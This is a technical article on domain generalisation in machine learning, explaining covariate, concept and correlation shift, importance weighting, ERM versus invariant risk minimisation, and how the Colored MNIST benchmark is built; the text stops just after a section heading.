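# Covariate shift and correlation shift in domain generalisation, and the benchmarks that tell them apart

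## Domain generalisation and two ways in which new data can differ

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on a new source that supplied no training examples. Each source is a domain, or environment, with its own joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ (such as photographs) and labels $Y$ (such as the animal in each photograph). A domain might be one hospital or one wildlife camera. The field dates from 2011. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), it began with a medical task, the automatic sorting of cells in flow cytometry data.

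A predictor that did well on its training domains can fail on a new one for two different reasons. The new inputs may look unlike anything in the training data, or a feature that was correlated with the label in training may no longer be. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) sorted datasets by which of these problems dominated and found that most specialised training methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups.

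### Cows, pastures and the worst case

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned, roughly, to label green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. If the training pictures come from two countries, and pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other, the difference is a useful clue that the link between cows and grass is strong but varies from place to place, while the appearance of the cows themselves stays the same.

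Pooling the pictures discards the evidence that the link between animal and landscape varies by country. Suppose the two countries supply equal numbers of pictures, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Classifying by landscape alone is then right for 85% of the pool, the average of 80% in one country and 90% in the other. In a third country, where every cow is on a beach and every camel is in a meadow, the same rule is always wrong.

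The risk of a predictor $f$ in a domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train: pool the examples from all training domains, ignore which domain each came from, and choose the model with the lowest average loss. It is a serious baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that a careful implementation of ERM held its own against the specialised methods of the time across seven datasets.

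But the usual formal goal of domain generalisation is something else, namely low risk in the worst domain that might come along:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training domains and all the unseen ones under consideration. An average over domains would be less demanding than the maximum, but it needs a distribution over domains. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that popular datasets have only three or four training domains, far too few to represent such a distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, however, typically scores domain generalisation by average error on the held-out domains.

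No predictor can cope with arbitrary domains, such as one where people call cows "camels", so *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) says that the choice of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ encodes one's assumptions about the future. Whether a feature counts as "invariant" or "spurious" also depends on this choice. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every domain considered, while a spurious feature's association with the label varies. Nagarajan and colleagues define the invariant features as those used by the classifier with the best worst-case performance, and the rest as spurious. Grass is therefore not spurious in itself, and would be a perfectly good feature if every future domain kept its cows on grass at the same rate.

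### Splitting the joint distribution

Any joint distribution factors as

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

and a new domain can differ in either factor. In covariate shift the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same: more beach pictures arrive, but each picture keeps the label it would have had before. In concept shift $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes, so that the same picture now has a different label, or a different probability of each label.

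*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a small numerical example of covariate shift. There is one input $x$, and the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$, a steep curve that crosses one half at zero. Training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and test inputs around −1 and 1. In both domains, an input of 1 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.993, and the best boundary between the classes is zero. The shift would not harm a classifier that used the true curve, but it might harm one that had estimated the curve only from inputs near −2 and 2.

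This is easy to forget. In a later illustration, the same paper moves one class's cluster from 1.5 to 0.5, states that $P(Y\mid X)$ has not changed, and then draws a new optimal boundary. These cannot all be true, because the prediction at a given $x$ that minimises errors depends only on $P(Y\mid X=x)$.

The joint distribution also factors as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$. If only $P(Y)$ changes, so that one class becomes more common, the change is called prior shift or label shift. It occurs in *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark built from first-person video, when one recording location is held out for testing, because the mix of activities there differs from the mix elsewhere. Ye and colleagues assume that this shift is absent, arguing that reweighting the samples can remove it, and the examples below also keep $P(Y)$ constant.

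### From whole inputs to single features

Covariate shift and concept shift are defined on the whole input, but the problem with the cows came from one part of it. We can therefore describe each picture by two features, the object's shape $S$ and a colour $C$, which is either the background's or the object's own. Correlation shift means that the association between the spurious feature $C$ and the label, $P(Y\mid C)$, changes between domains. Ye and colleagues, who introduced the term, apply it to feature values that occur in both domains. They use the term diversity shift when a value occurs in only one domain, and they give formulas for measuring both shifts.

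How do the two levels relate? By the law of total probability,

$$P(Y\mid C=c) = \sum_s P(Y\mid S=s,\,C=c)\;P(S=s\mid C=c)$$

The first factor on the right is the labelling of whole inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$. The second describes which shapes come in which colours, and is determined by $P(X)$. A change in either factor can alter the left-hand side, so a correlation shift can also be a covariate shift, without any concept shift.

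A correlation shift can be a change in $P(X)$ alone. Suppose each image shows a zero or a one, equally often, in red or green ink, and the label is always the digit shown. In training, 90% of ones are green and 90% of zeros are red. At test, both figures are 10%. The probability that a green digit is a one therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which is a severe correlation shift. But each image has the same label in both domains, so only $P(X)$ has changed, with green ones, for example, falling from 45% of the images to 5%.

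Now add noise. Let the label agree with the shape only 80% of the time, and let the ink follow the label, agreeing with it in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. For a green image of a one, the probability of the label "one" in training is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1} \approx 0.97$$

and at test it is $0.08/0.26 \approx 0.31$. It is the same image, and the best guess has flipped. Colored MNIST, the best-known dataset of coloured digits, follows this pattern with rates of its own.

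| What changes between training and test | $P(Y\mid C)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | What a perfect learner with unlimited training data would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits turn blue; ink was never linked to the label | no link in either domain | same | Predict from shape in the colours it has seen; its answers on blue digits remain open |
| The ink–label link reverses; shape settles the label | 0.9 becomes 0.1 for "one" given green | same | Predict from shape, and be right at test |
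| The ink–label link reverses; shape agrees with the label 80% of the time | 0.9 becomes 0.1 for "one" given green | changes | Rely on ink, and be wrong on 90% of test images |

For the blue digits, "$P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same" is an assumption that no training image can check, because the training distribution's support (the set of inputs it can produce) contains no blue digits. More data from the same distribution would not help, and the model's predictions on blue digits depend on how it extrapolates.

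If the link between colour and digit is reversed but the labels are exact, unlimited data do help, because the training set contains some red 1s and some green 0s. If every 1 in the training set had been green, a red 1 would be a new kind of input, and the learner would have the same problem as it had with blue digits. Real networks are also imperfect learners. Nagarajan and colleagues show ERM using the background even where shape fully determines the label.

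With noisy labels, even a learner that makes the best possible predictions on the training distribution fails at test. Ink is right 90% of the time in training and shape only 80%, so the best guess in training is to follow the ink whenever the two disagree. This gives 90% accuracy in training and 10% at test, whereas predicting from shape alone would give 80% in both. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a class of linear and polynomial models, ERM likewise keeps using the spurious feature even with infinite data. Under covariate shift, ERM does converge to the right answer, because the relationship between the whole input and the label stays the same.

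### What different authors call these shifts

The terminology has long been inconsistent. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that most authors used "covariate shift" for a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$, while Cieslak and Chawla used it for a changing one. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed reserving "concept shift" for problems where $P(X)$ stays fixed, at least when the inputs cause the label. They put problems where both factors change in a catch-all class, which they considered impossible to solve at the time. The noisy coloured digits belong to that class when factored as $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$. Ink and shape match in 74% of training images and 26% of test images, so $P(X)$ changes too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* allows covariate and concept shift to occur together, which is the more useful convention for this kind of data.

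Learning theorists mostly keep these two terms but give them shorter names. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses "X shift" and "Y|X shift", and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* uses "posterior drift" for a conditional $P(Y\mid X)$ that varies across domains. Some benchmark builders use the distinction to design their tests. *Ego4OOD* aims for a lot of covariate shift and little concept shift, arguing that this combination gives the most informative test of generalisation. The noisy coloured digits would be a poor test by that standard, so the standard favours testing for one kind of failure over the other.

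"Diversity shift" and "correlation shift" are terms from the benchmark literature that grew out of *OoD-Bench*. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) adopt them in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, with digits rotated to new angles as the example of diversity shift and Colored MNIST as the example of correlation shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, a paper on tabular data, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. This is hard to reconcile with the original definition, because the digits with a reversed link and exact labels undergo a covariate shift even though both domains contain the same shapes and colours.

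In work on graph data, *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022) goes further and treats correlation shift as another name for concept shift and diversity shift as another name for covariate shift. This leaves out cases where a correlation changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) defines covariate shift in words as new environment features appearing at test time, but its formula keeps the distribution of graphs given the label fixed. That formula describes label shift, and it cannot hold if test graphs contain new features.

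A rival scheme avoids most of this by working with attributes from the start. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) take a label, such as shape, and a nuisance attribute, such as colour, and classify shifts by whether $P(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute})$ or $P(\text{attribute})$ changes between training and test. A change in the first is a "spurious correlation". A change in the second is "low-data drift" if some attribute values were rare in training and "unseen data shift" if they were absent. Their test sets spread all attribute values evenly, so a spurious link vanishes at test, which is a milder test than the digit examples above, where the link reverses.

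"Subpopulation shift" has two meanings. Koh and colleagues use it for cases in which every test domain was present in training and only the proportions change, and the usual score is the error on the worst domain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use it as an umbrella term for spurious correlations, imbalanced attributes, imbalanced classes, and attributes with no training data, the last of which Koh and colleagues' definition excludes.

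### Where a spurious link comes from

The split into covariate and concept shift does not specify what caused a shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates this with a single covariate shift that could have arisen from several different causes. Kaur and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that can link colour and label.

One is selection: some filter decides which examples enter the dataset, and the filter depends on both colour and label. Arjovsky and colleagues blame selection for the cows. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine training data limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many, while most romantic comedies do, then genre predicts rating within the sample, and the link changes as soon as the model has to rate all films.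 What selection does to $P(Y\mid X)$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y\mid X,\text{kept}) = P(Y\mid X)\,\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid X,Y)}{P(\text{kept}\mid X)}$$

If the filter depends only on the input, the fraction equals one and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not change. Ahuja and colleagues used such a filter to build a version of the coloured digits with a spurious correlation and a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$. If the filter also depends on the label in ways that cannot be determined from the input, $P(Y\mid X)$ can change.

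A common cause can also make a correlation differ between domains. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, which raises both the sentiment of their reviews and the number of "helpful" votes they receive. Sentiment then predicts helpfulness, and the strength of this correlation depends on how many of the products are books. The correlation therefore changes in a new domain with more books, even though both causal relationships stay the same.

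Finally, the spurious feature may be an effect of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three scalar variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$.

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The variance of $X_1$ is also $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. A regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Because the effect, $X_2$, predicts the label much better than the cause, $X_1$, any learner that minimises error will rely on it, and its predictions will be absurd in a new domain that sets $X_2$ to a million. Colored MNIST is of this type because the ink depends on the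 label. Ahuja and colleagues object that many real datasets are not, since a person labels an image that already exists, so they built variants based on selection and common causes.

Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ changes depends on more than the mechanism. If shape determines the label exactly, colour adds no information once the shape is known, and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same under all three mechanisms. If shape leaves some uncertainty about the label, colour generally helps to predict it when the two share a cause or when colour is an effect of the label. That extra information does not carry over to the new data, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

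The right remedy depends on why the spurious feature is correlated with the label. Many methods force a network's internal representation to be statistically independent of the spurious feature. Kaur and colleagues show that this is the right constraint when the correlation comes from a common cause. When it comes from selection, or from the label affecting the feature, the independence should hold within each class instead. They also prove that no single fixed constraint of this sort is correct for every mechanism.

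The data can sometimes reveal which mechanism links an attribute to the label. Suppose all the relevant attributes are recorded and all are linked to the label in the same way. If the label is independent of the domain given the attribute, the link came from selection. If that test fails but the input is independent of the domain given both the attribute and the label, the attribute is an effect of the label. If both tests fail, the attribute and the label have a common cause. These tests are unreliable when the mix of shapes also varies between domains, and someone who knows how the data were generated must then identify the mechanism.

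## How ERM fails when only the inputs change

Under ideal conditions, covariate shift does no harm. With squared loss, let $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ be the average label at input $x$. Covariate shift leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ alone, so $m$ is the same function in every domain, and the risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_e}\big[(f(X)-m(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_e}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

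The second term does not depend on $f$, and the first is zero when $f=m$. So $m$ has the lowest possible risk in every domain, however often each input occurs there. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the equivalent argument for log loss. ERM will find $m$ if the model class contains it, the data are unlimited, and the support of the training inputs covers that of the test inputs.

Ahuja and colleagues put sample sizes on this in their Proposition 4. It compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for a representation of the inputs on which one classifier is best in every training domain at once. The proposition assumes squared loss, a finite model class $\mathcal{H}$ that contains $m$, a loss of at most $L$ with a gradient of at most $L'$, and the same input support in every domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM's expected risk over the training domains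 is within $\nu$ of the best possible if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

For IRM the corresponding number is

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\;\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the slack in IRM's constraint. Only the first of the two expressions grows with the model class, so for a large class it dominates, and IRM then needs slightly more data than ERM. With a million candidate models and $\delta=0.05$, the difference is 4%. If $\nu$ is also smaller than the smallest gap in risk between any two models in the class, both methods return $m$ itself.

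These sample sizes are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so the proposition does not rule out one method doing better in practice. Ahuja and colleagues tested this on their coloured digits, using a colour link created by selection and a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$. They trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images, with ten runs at each size. The two methods had similar test errors at every size. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explains why this is expected. Under covariate shift the whole input already has a stable relationship with the label, so a method that only looks for stable relationships offers no advantage over ERM.

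### A model that is too simple

Now suppose the model class does not contain $m$. Let $y=x^2$ exactly, with training inputs uniform on $[0,1]$, and fit a straight line. The best slope is $\operatorname{Cov}(x,x^2)/\operatorname{Var}(x)=\tfrac{1}{12}/\tfrac{1}{12}=1$ and the best intercept is $\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16$, so with unlimited data ERM returns $x-\tfrac16$. Its mean squared error on $[0,1]$ is $1/180$, or about 0.0056. On test inputs uniform on $[1,2]$ the error of the same line is

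$$\int_1^2\big(x^2-x+\tfrac16\big)^2dx=\frac{241}{180}\approx 1.34$$

which is 241 times as large. Yet straight lines are not inherently bad on $[1,2]$: the line $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ has an error of only $1/180$ there. A line can approximate the curve well on either interval, but it has to be a different line, and the distribution of the training inputs determines which one ERM picks.

In this example, the model is too simple and the training data contain nothing from $[1,2]$. To separate these two problems, let the training inputs be uniform on $[0,2]$. ERM now returns $2x-\tfrac23$, whose error on $[1,2]$ is about 0.089, still sixteen times that of the best line for that interval. More data from the same training distribution will not reduce this error.

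The classical remedy is importance weighting, which Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied to this problem. Let $p$ be the density of the training inputs and $q$ that of the test inputs. Multiply the loss on each training example by

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The average weighted loss on the training distribution then equals the ordinary loss on the test distribution, because $p$ cancels:

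$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid x\big]\,p(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

In the example with training inputs on $[0,2]$, the weight is 2 for inputs above 1 and zero for those below. Weighted training therefore returns $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, and the test error falls from 0.089 to 0.0056. If the training inputs lie only in $[0,1]$, however, $w$ is undefined on all of $[1,2]$ because $p$ is zero there. Every training example has weight zero, so the weighted loss is zero for every line.

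Estimating the weights also requires some knowledge of $q$, usually from a sample of unlabelled test inputs. Domain generalisation provides no such sample, so importance weighting is a tool for the related problem of domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled data from the new domain.

Weighting is not always worthwhile even there. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied parametric models trained with log loss, for which ERM is the same thing as maximum likelihood. If the model class contains the true conditional distribution, they prove, no algorithm beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its excess risk on the test domain is of order

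$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much an example from the training or test domain reveals about the parameters. If the class does not contain the truth, weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases, provided that $w$ is bounded.

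Suppose again that we fit a straight line, that the truth really is a line plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. The trace is 2 for a test on $[0,1]$ and 14 for a test on $[1,2]$, so the fitted line's expected squared distance from the truth is about $2\sigma^2/n$ on the first interval and $14\sigma^2/n$ on the second. Testing outside the training support multiplies this error by seven, but the error still shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. So a gap in support need not make ERM fail if the form of the model is right and the training data determine its parameters.

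Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are expressive enough that they almost always contain the true relationship between inputs and labels, which would make weighting unnecessary. I would not rely on their theorem for this, because it also requires the number of examples to grow polynomially with the number of parameters, and large networks often have more parameters than examples.

### Regions with few training examples

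Next, suppose the model class contains $m$ and the training support covers the test support, but some inputs are common at test and rare in training. The excess risk at test is the average of $w(X)(f(X)-m(X))^2$ over the training distribution, so

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)-R_{\text{test}}(m)\;\le\;\max_x w(x)\,\big(R_{\text{train}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(m)\big)$$

If 1% of the training inputs and all the test inputs lie in $[1,2]$, $w$ is 100 there. A predictor whose training risk is within 0.001 of the best can then have a test risk 0.1 above the best, if all its mistakes are in that region.

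The same problem affects Proposition 4. Two models that differ only on a region with 1% of the training data have risks at most $L/100$ apart. To guarantee that ERM can tell them apart, $\nu$ must be smaller than that difference, which raises the sufficient sample size to at least $80{,}000\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. ERM is still guaranteed to find $m$ with enough data, but that may be far more than is available.

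Importance weighting corrects the emphasis but increases the variance. With 1,000 training examples, about ten fall in $[1,2]$, and the weighted fit depends on those ten alone. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between zero (ordinary ERM) and one (full weighting). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) says this exponent trades off correcting the shift against inflating the variance, and argues that choosing a single value ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best.

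Importance weighting works even less well with high-dimensional inputs, for reasons explained in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The density ratio has to describe every change in the inputs, including changes irrelevant to the label. Suppose that 1% of the training digits and all of the test digits are blue, and that colour is irrelevant to the label. The correct weights are 100 for blue digits and zero for the rest, so weighting discards 99% of the training data for no benefit. In a representation that keeps shape and drops colour, every example would have a weight of one.

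Jiao and colleagues therefore learn a low-dimensional representation from the training labels, estimate the density ratio in that space, and fit a weighted predictor. If the representation keeps all the information in the input about the label, their bound on the excess risk improves from order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ to order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, ignoring logarithms, where $p$ is the dimension of the input, $d$ is the dimension of the representation, and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the functions to be learned. For $p=100$, $d=5$ and $\beta=2$, ten times as much data lowers the old bound by 4% and the new one by 40%. The method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants across six datasets. It still requires the training support to cover the test support, and a representation learned from training labels may discard information that matters in the new domain.

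### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

Importance weights help a simple model because it has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network may fit its training set without error. If a regression network passes through every training point, its training loss is zero under any importance weights.

Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so the argument needs another step. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a theorem of Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers on linearly separable data. As training continues, the parameters keep growing, and the few points nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss. The boundary converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on where the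 points lie, not on their importance weights.

Byrd and Lipton tested whether something similar happens in realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer had any clear relation to the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random initialisation. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the classes overlapped, made little difference.

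Their weights depended on the class, not the input, so this is indirect evidence about covariate shift. But the margin argument applies to any fixed positive weights, including ones that depend on the input. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the effect, again with weights by class.

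The effect of weighting does not vanish in every setting. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to disappear, whereas practitioners usually stop after three or four. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation in a residual network, but dropout did not. Weighting is therefore awkward to use, because the strength of the correction depends on a regularisation setting unrelated to the shift. Removing examples from one class, by contrast, did change the predictions.

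$P(X)$ can still matter to a network that fits its training data perfectly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites Sagawa and colleagues, who used a model with 100% training accuracy and improved its accuracy on rare groups of images by minimising the risk of the worst group. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that this method relies on heavy regularisation, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding on the L2 penalty.

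### Regions with no training examples

Where the training distribution has no support, as with digits rotated to new angles in Rotated MNIST, the predictions depend on the model's built-in preferences, or inductive bias. The table shows how much these preferences can matter, using the mean squared errors of four predictors trained on unlimited data from the curve $y=x^2$ on $[0,1]$.

| Predictor | Error on $[0,1]$ | Error on $[1,2]$ |
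|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth curve that continues along its tangent beyond 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Straight line | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Decision tree with very fine splits, constant beyond 1 | about 0 | 2.53 |

The quadratic, the smooth curve and the tree all have essentially no error on the training distribution, so no data from $[0,1]$ can distinguish them. The tree would also beat the straight line on validation data from the same interval, although its error on $[1,2]$ is almost twice the line's.

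The definition of covariate shift is ambiguous for test inputs outside the support of the training distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* points out that the training distribution determines $P(Y\mid X)$ only on its support. Elsewhere $P(Y\mid X)$ can take any value, so an average of the difference between the two domains' labelling rules over the test inputs is arbitrary. The paper instead pairs test inputs with nearby training inputs and compares their labels. This quantity is well defined, but its usefulness for predicting errors depends on the predictor changing slowly as the input changes.

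Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a particular inductive bias helps on tabular data. Their model is a sum of splines (smooth piecewise functions), each depending on one or two features. They compared it with LightGBM, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees. An additive model might predict better in a region with no data because each feature value, and each pair of values, in that region can still appear elsewhere in the data.

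An evolutionary algorithm made the holes by searching each dataset for connected regions that a simple learner, trained on the remaining data, would predict badly. This produced test regions for 40 regression datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues measured how far each model's $R^2$ dropped between an ordinary test set and the held-out regions. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, and it can be arbitrarily negative. The comparison excluded 18 datasets on which both models failed, both did very well, or neither had learned the original task.

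On the remaining 22 datasets, the spline model's $R^2$ dropped by 0.247 less on average (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). The one-tailed p-value was 0.006 from a bootstrap and 0.023 from a t-test. The spline model had the smaller drop on 18 datasets, but the median advantage was only about 0.12. The mean is higher because two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage. The study's own rules should have excluded one of them, on laptop prices, because both models had a negative $R^2$ on its held-out regions. Without it, the mean advantage is about 0.16 and the t-test p-value is about 0.03.

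The exclusions matter more. On two of the excluded datasets, both about computer processor activity, the spline model's $R^2$ was −111 and −232, compared with −5.7 and −5.5 for LightGBM. With all 40 datasets included, the spline model's average drop would be larger than LightGBM's by about 8, almost entirely because of these two. A smooth curve can apparently fill a gap better than a tree most of the time but occasionally be very wrong, whereas a tree's predictions stay closer to the labels it has seen. Those failures count against the splines if the aim is to perform well on the worst domain, which is the usual formal goal of domain generalisation.

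No inductive bias is safe in every case. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for learners that have labelled training data and also unlabelled test inputs, which is more than domain generalisation allows. They consider three assumptions:

- covariate shift;
- similar input distributions, as measured by the regions on which two classifiers in the model class can disagree;
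- a single classifier in the class with low error in both domains.

Covariate shift plus only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee low test error. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the learner at least a 50% chance of a test error of 50% or more. The second and third assumptions together are enough, even for plain ERM, so adding covariate shift is unnecessary.

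Their simplest example places points at small, equal steps along a line. The training distribution contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test distribution only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. A classifier that splits the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. Covariate shift holds because the sets share no points, so their labels never conflict. ERM still gets nearly every test point wrong. A learner that guessed 1 for the even points would do no better overall, because the test labels could equally well have been 0, and neither the training labels nor the unlabelled test inputs would show which was true. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to one.

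Importance weighting is vulnerable to the same ambiguity. In another pair of examples, the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 on a short stretch near the right-hand end and label 1 everywhere else. The test inputs all come from the final stretch, to the right of the one labelled 0. The classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, and ERM minimises training error by misclassifying the final stretch as 0. If the test labels are 1, weighting takes ERM from always wrong to always right, and if they are 0, it does the reverse. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but placing the training and test inputs at alternating points restores it.

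These are worst cases, with labels that can alternate between neighbouring points, and a smoothness assumption would exclude many of them. They do not require the training and test supports to be strictly disjoint. Ben-David and colleagues note that if every missing point had a tiny probability in training, a sample of realistic size would still be unlikely to contain it. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under much stronger assumptions about how the two domains relate. In some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the test domain, but domain generalisation methods have no access to these.

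## Colored MNIST, and why ERM learns the colour

Colored MNIST contains the noisy coloured digits described earlier, on which even a perfect learner fails at test, and its shift is not pure covariate shift. To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### The recipe

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
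2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result, $Y$, is the label for both training and scoring.
3. Flip $Y$ with probability $p$ to get the colour $C$. The colour-flip rate $p$ is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if $C=1$ and green if $C=0$.

Ahuja and colleagues rebuilt the dataset. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images equally between the two training domains and used its 10,000 test images for the third.

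Grouping the digits gives two classes, one for each colour. Because of the label noise, a model that recognises every digit from its shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than shape does in both.

The two training rates have to differ, because that difference is the only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable. If both rates were 0.15, colour and shape would each have a constant relationship with the label, and colour would predict it more accurately. The test rate of 0.9 reverses the link between colour and label. A rate of 0.5 would only remove the link, and a model that relied on colour would score 50%, the same as guessing.

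It also matters that step 3 starts from the noisy label. If it started from the preliminary label, colour would contain no information about which labels step 2 had flipped. Colour would match the final label in only 70% of images at a flip rate of 0.1 ($0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1$) and 65% at a rate of 0.2, so shape would be the better predictor and ERM would gain nothing by using colour. Anyone rebuilding the dataset can check for this mistake by measuring the percentage of digits 5–9 that are red. For flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it should be about 70%, 65% and 30%, whereas the faulty version gives 90%, 80% and 10%.

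Some results tables label the three domains +90%, +80% and −90%, for flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A plus sign marks the percentage of images in which colour and label agree, and a minus sign marks the percentage in which they disagree. These percentages are not correlation coefficients, which would be 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* instead describes each domain by the chance that a green digit belongs to class 1, which is 90%, 80% and 10% in the three domains. Green therefore goes with class 1 in that paper and in the version by Ahuja and colleagues, whereas red does in the original. Swapping the colours is harmless as long as it is done in all three domains. Arjovsky and colleagues list the 0.2 domain first and Ahuja and colleagues list the 0.1 domain first, so "environment 1" is ambiguous.

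### The best predictor for the training data

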